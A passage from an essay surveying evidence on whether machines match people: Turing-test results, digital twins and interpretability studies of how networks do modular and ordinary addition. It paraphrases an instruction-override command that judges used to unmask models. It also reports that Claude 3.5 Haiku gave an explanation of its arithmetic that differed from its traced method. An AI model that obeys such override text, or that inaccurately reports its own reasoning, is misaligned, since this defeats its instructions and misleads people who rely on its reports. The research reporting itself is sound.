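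Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time and doesn't know much. The researchers added delays that imitated reading, thinking and typing. They also tested ELIZA, Weizenbaum's keyword program, which Block had described.

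| Machine | Games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Judges could not reliably pick out the person when the other player was GPT-4.5 or Llama with the persona, so Jones and Bergen concluded that both models had passed. Later tests have had similar results on a smaller scale. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish test of 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three judges were undecided. The researchers had predicted that the Finnish language and setting would expose the machine. With so few games, the true rate of correct decisions could be from about a third to two thirds. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into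 group discussions in which everyone was both player and judge, and found that people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. If its outputs had been indistinguishable from those of the people it played against, judges would have chosen it about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in 73 per cent of games. The machine's behaviour therefore differed from the other players' in some way that judges could detect, and they took the difference as a sign that it was human.

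The judges' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They often gave writing style as the reason for their verdicts. The judges who did best said something strange or typed commands meant to override a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had heard before. Like the disturbances that separated the crab circuits, these inputs fall outside the normal range.

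Fooling one judge is very weak evidence of anything, since ELIZA fooled nearly a quarter of its judges. A high rate over hundreds of games is good evidence that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short typed conversation, which Jones and Bergen call substitutability. It does not establish that the machine would keep matching a person in a longer conversation, because the median game had only eight messages. If one in twenty of a machine's replies revealed that it was a machine, a judge who sent four messages would have an 81 per cent chance of seeing no such reply. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, and only indirectly of intelligence.

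### Passing for a particular person

A machine can pass for a person without resembling anyone in particular. Researchers have also tried to imitate specific people with digital twins, which are language models given a large amount of information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins of people from two-hour interviews. They divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, because people often change their answers when asked again. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on questions from a large American social survey, and 0.86 when they were also given survey answers. Twins based only on facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. The interview-based twins scored 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

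*Twin-2K-500* (2025) built digital twins of more than 2,000 people who had each answered over 500 questions. The twins answered new questions with 71.7 per cent accuracy, which was 87.7 per cent of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that later ones have surpassed. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the more recent GPT-5.4-nano. It predicted 57.3 per cent of new answers exactly when given people's earlier answers as one long transcript, and 62.3 per cent when those answers were reorganised around the question being asked.

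Dividing by a person's own consistency makes these scores fairer, but it can also make a twin's score too high. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 70 per cent of the time, at random. They will agree with themselves 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A twin that always says "yes" will agree with them 70 per cent of the time and score about 1.2, even though it doesn't reproduce the variation in their answers. A perfect score on this scale would therefore not show that the twin and the person have the same input-output behaviour.

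Much of a twin's accuracy also comes from knowing what people in general are like. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had a full set of personal answers with several alternatives:

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full set of personal answers | 0.748 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 |

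Hundreds of personal answers improved on demographic facts by only 0.002, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that most models stayed close to what is typical of the population on personality questionnaires. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. Because most people are near the average, a model can have a low average error and still miss what sets one person apart.

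*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest test so far of the case this inquiry began with. A language model imitated one of the researchers in conversation. It could search ten years of the researcher's private messages. In 20 rounds, a friend or colleague chatted with the researcher and the model together and had to say which was which, and was right in 13. In another ten rounds, the model competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and the judge chose the model seven times.

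Both results are compatible with guessing, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge. They are also compatible with a large difference, because 13 out of 20 fits a true success rate between about 43 and 82 per cent. The game was also easier for the model than real life. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, for at most ten minutes. The rules forbade unrelated personal questions that a real friend could ask, such as what the judge had given the researcher for a birthday.

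Wellyanto and colleagues describe another project, the Individual Turing Test, in which judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from a volunteer with a ten-year archive of messages. Current methods were far better at fooling strangers than at fooling the volunteer's acquaintances. Someone who knows a person well can recognise a wrong reply that would seem natural to a stranger.

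No published study has shown a machine that matches one person over the realistic range of inputs, even if typed words are the only outputs that count. Larger experiments would help, since researchers would need about 85 independent rounds of the personal game, instead of 20, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting judges who are right 65 per cent of the time. But each round would still sample only ten minutes of the decades of conversation that the imitated person would have.

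## What is found inside trained networks

Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read every number in it and repeat every calculation it makes, which nobody can do with a brain. Researchers can therefore check directly whether systems with the same outputs reach them by the same process.

A large network computes millions of intermediate values, so reading them doesn't explain what they do. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies a concept or partial result, form a hypothesis about what it contributes, and alter it to see whether the output changes as predicted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their company, Anthropic. Asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found internal activity that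 corresponded to Texas, which the question doesn't mention. When they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although it also linked Dallas to Austin more directly.

### Addition on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. The simplest way to do such sums is to store a table of 144 answers, one for each pair of hours, and look up row 7, column 8.

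Another method turns the numbers into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3 o'clock. A network can do this by representing each number as a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos A, sin A), and multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The points for 7 and 8 are about (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The formulas give (0, 1), which is the point at 90°.

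Neel Nanda and colleagues reported this method in small transformers, the type of network used in language models. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called it the Clock. They trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock and described a second method, the Pizza, which starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two points. For 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is (−0.68, −0.68), in the direction 225°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock again. Every pair of hours that adds up to 3 has a midpoint on the same line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

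The Pizza doubles the angle without multiplying the inputs together, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can easily compute an absolute value, since adding one unit's response to z and another's response to −z gives |z|. If the midpoint is (x, y), a simple version of the method computes:

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 7 and 8 these come to 0 and 0.97, which again points towards 90°.

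With a single circle, the Pizza method cannot add hours on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 gives 8 and 2 + 8 gives 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint. This affects 12 of the 144 sums. A second circle with all the angles doubled can help. On that circle 1 and 7 both lie at 60°, and the opposite direction, 240°, is the direction of 8 on the original circle. The trained networks used several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, but with six it got them all right.

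Clock and Pizza networks both reached perfect accuracy. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on the strength of its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock method, and wider networks needed stronger attention to do so. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

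The two methods are equivalent if only the final answer counts as an output, but not if the outputs include the score that a network gives each possible answer. The Pizza's score for the right answer is lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, about 0.71 for 0 + 3 compared with 0.97 for 7 + 8. The Clock gives the right answer the same score in both cases.

### One method or two

Two papers from 2025 disputed the conclusion that the networks had learned different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that Clock and Pizza networks both follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets several smaller clocks replace a large one.

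One can add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock by working separately with remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 3, which add up to 3, or 0 on a 3-hour clock. They leave remainders of 3 and 0 when divided by 4, which add up to 3. The answer is 3, the only hour that is a multiple of 3 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

A 59-hour clock has no such exact division, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that each group of neurons instead favours answers that are close together on its own circle. One group narrows down the answer only roughly, but several groups with different circles together identify it. The number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the clock, so a much larger clock needs only a few more.

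McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits that carry out this scheme may be very different. They compare the scheme to a search procedure that one programmer implements with a queue and another with a linked list. The methods can then be the same under one description and different under another:

| Description of the method | Clock | Pizza | 144-entry table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
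| Combines partial answers from several circles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers | Yes | No | No |

A claim that a machine works "as a person does" also has to specify a level of description. A machine and a person might divide a problem into the same parts but solve each part differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made a stronger claim, which conflicts with the earlier account whatever level of description is chosen. They examined the signals entering the first layer of neurons after attention, using a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the signals in the group they studied formed the disc produced by adding two points on a circle, as expected for the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does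 not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, the best-known example of networks learning two algorithms for one task is largely a mistake. But Zhong and colleagues did find differences between the networks they compared. In one test, they measured how similarly small changes to the two input numbers affected the scores. The similarity was 99 per cent in the Pizza network and 33 per cent in the Clock network, and a shared disc in one layer doesn't by itself explain that gap.

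### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model works along parallel routes. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 to get a rough sum near 92. Another finds the last digit using the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same parallel routes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation differs from its method because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

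A person who carried the 1 could give the same answer and the same explanation, so the model in this study matches a person's outputs even though its process differs from the one it describes. But an inaccurate explanation doesn't distinguish the model from people, because people also misreport how they reached an answer.

The model reuses its stored fact about 6 and 9 in different settings, which a pure lookup table doesn't do. The same internal activity appeared when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the activity for 6 + 9 with activity for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

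*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three other language models add by a method like the Clock. They represent each number on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for the number's size. To add two numbers, they produce the helix representation of the sum. The models may have learned different methods, or researchers using different tools may have found different aspects of a similar one.

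Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in a simplified replacement for the model, then tested their main conclusions by altering the original model. They got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those covered a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers disagree about how different the networks in the clock example are. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a much more obvious difference between two networks that draw a skull.

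The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network produced each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same layout as the skull's, started it from random weights and trained it conventionally to reproduce the picture. The two skulls look identical. The pixel positions are the networks' only inputs, so the pictures compare the networks on every input rather than a sample.

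The researchers also displayed each unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular, with no clear symmetry until the final layer.

Changing single weights made the difference between the networks visible in the pictures they produced. In the bred network, changing one weight might open the mouth or make one eye wink while leaving a recognisable skull. In the trained network, such changes distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of units, in case the trained network was just as orderly at that level, and changed many weights together in random directions. They still found the difference.

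The uniqueness theorems don't rule out such a result, because they cover only tanh networks without redundant units, and the skull networks mix several kinds of unit. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" and argue that similar disorder could limit how well large models learn and deal with new situations. Their evidence about large models is much weaker than their evidence from the skulls, where they could inspect both networks completely. In one example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it didn't have a single procedure for counting things, but wrong answers alone don't show what it did instead.

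### Many explanations of one network

Complete access to a network still may not give a single account of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to report whether exactly one of two binary inputs was 1. This is the odd-or-even task with two digits. There are several ways to do it with simpler logical steps, including:

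(a or b) and not (a and b)
(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They first found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. They then tried to assign a logical step to each unit in those parts, and found an average of 535.8 consistent assignments per part. This gave more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

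Méloux and colleagues also started with two possible algorithms and searched the network for internal activity that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate results, even when they altered that activity. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

Larger networks generally had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because this left it less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have the same problem, but think anyone who says so should explain why it would disappear.

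The researchers knew every weight and value in the network, so they knew its exact calculation, but they couldn't settle which simplified algorithm it implemented. This matters when comparing a machine with a person, because the two have no neurons in common and can share a process only under some simplified description.

A simplified description can also fit too easily. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. This is a version of the objection that computation depends on the observer. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only simple translations, but then they need a reason to think the network stores its information in a simple form.

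### Whether capable networks become alike

There is also evidence that different networks develop similar internal representations. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. Two networks have similar representations if inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

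To measure this, the researchers compared nearest neighbours. Suppose two networks receive the same 1,000 photographs. For each photograph, the researchers list the ten others that produce the most similar activity in the first network, then do the same for the second. If the two lists share four photographs on average, the score is 0.4. Unrelated lists would share about one per cent.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better the language model, the more its grouping of the captions tended to match the vision networks' grouping of the pictures, even though some of the networks had learned only from text and others only from images.

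Their explanation is that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows a network's options. This loosely resembles the theorem that sufficiently capable agents must encode the same facts about their environment. Networks trained only to draw one skull aren't constrained in this way, so the results of Kumar and colleagues don't contradict the hypothesis.

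Later tests support a narrower version:

- The way of measuring similarity matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour score.
- Some of the similarity may be accidental. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adjusted the scores by comparing them with those for randomly paired inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes this work to suggest that part of the reported convergence may be spurious correlation.
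- The number of test inputs affects the score. With more photographs, the ten nearest are closer together and harder to agree on, so a low score on a large test can be partly an effect of scale, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out.
- The similarity between vision and language is limited. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that networks of different kinds are still much less alike than networks of the same kind.

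*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) adds that two models may match on which sentences are close neighbours but not on the overall pattern of distances, or the reverse. A single score therefore cannot show that two models represent everything alike.

### Comparing networks with brains

Researchers can also compare networks with brains by giving people and a network the same pictures or sentences, then checking whether the recorded brain activity and the network's activity follow similar patterns. Huh and colleagues cite research going back to 2014 that found substantial similarity. They suggest that brains and networks become alike because they share the task of efficiently extracting the structure of images, text and sounds.

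If brains share the representation that networks are converging on, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests this prediction.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found a more detailed correspondence. It separated the activity of vision networks into parts for content and style, and the activity of language models into parts for grammar and meaning. Disrupting one kind of processing could spare the other, even though the same units took part in both. These parts also corresponded to the known organisation of the brain's visual and language areas.

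These findings are evidence that some networks and brains organise information in similar ways. Comparing their answers alone could not have shown this. But part of the similarity may come from simple features of the material. If long sentences produce more activity than short ones in both a brain and a network, the two will partly match even if they process grammar very differently. Brain recordings also combine the activity of many neurons or sample only a few, so they would not reveal most of the steps that researchers can trace in an artificial network.

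### Similar representations and different procedures

Even if two systems had identical representations, they might not follow the same procedure. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) studied this in *Not all solutions are created equal*, using networks simple enough to analyse exactly. Such a network turns an input x into an internal representation Ax, then into an output BAx, where A and B are tables of weights. Another network can use the same A with a different B, so that its representations are identical but its outputs differ. A third can transform the representation and reverse the transformation in B, as in Anderson's argument about mental imagery, so that its output is still BAx even though its representations may look quite different.

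*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similarity on every task derived from the input. It defines similarity by the information that one could extract from a representation, so two representations with the same information can support the same tasks even if the networks use that information differently.

Two methods can start from the same internal representation and process it differently. Zhong and colleagues describe two such methods, the Clock and the Pizza, which both begin with the same points on a circle. The Clock multiplies the points' coordinates, while the Pizza takes their midpoint. A comparison of the points alone would give a perfect score and miss this difference.

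Braun and colleagues found that representations can vary less freely in networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights, because these networks have to use representations suited to the task. Connections in the brain are also noisy, which may partly explain why networks and brains have similar representations. If so, the similarity would show that both had to cope with noise, but not that they carry out the same steps.
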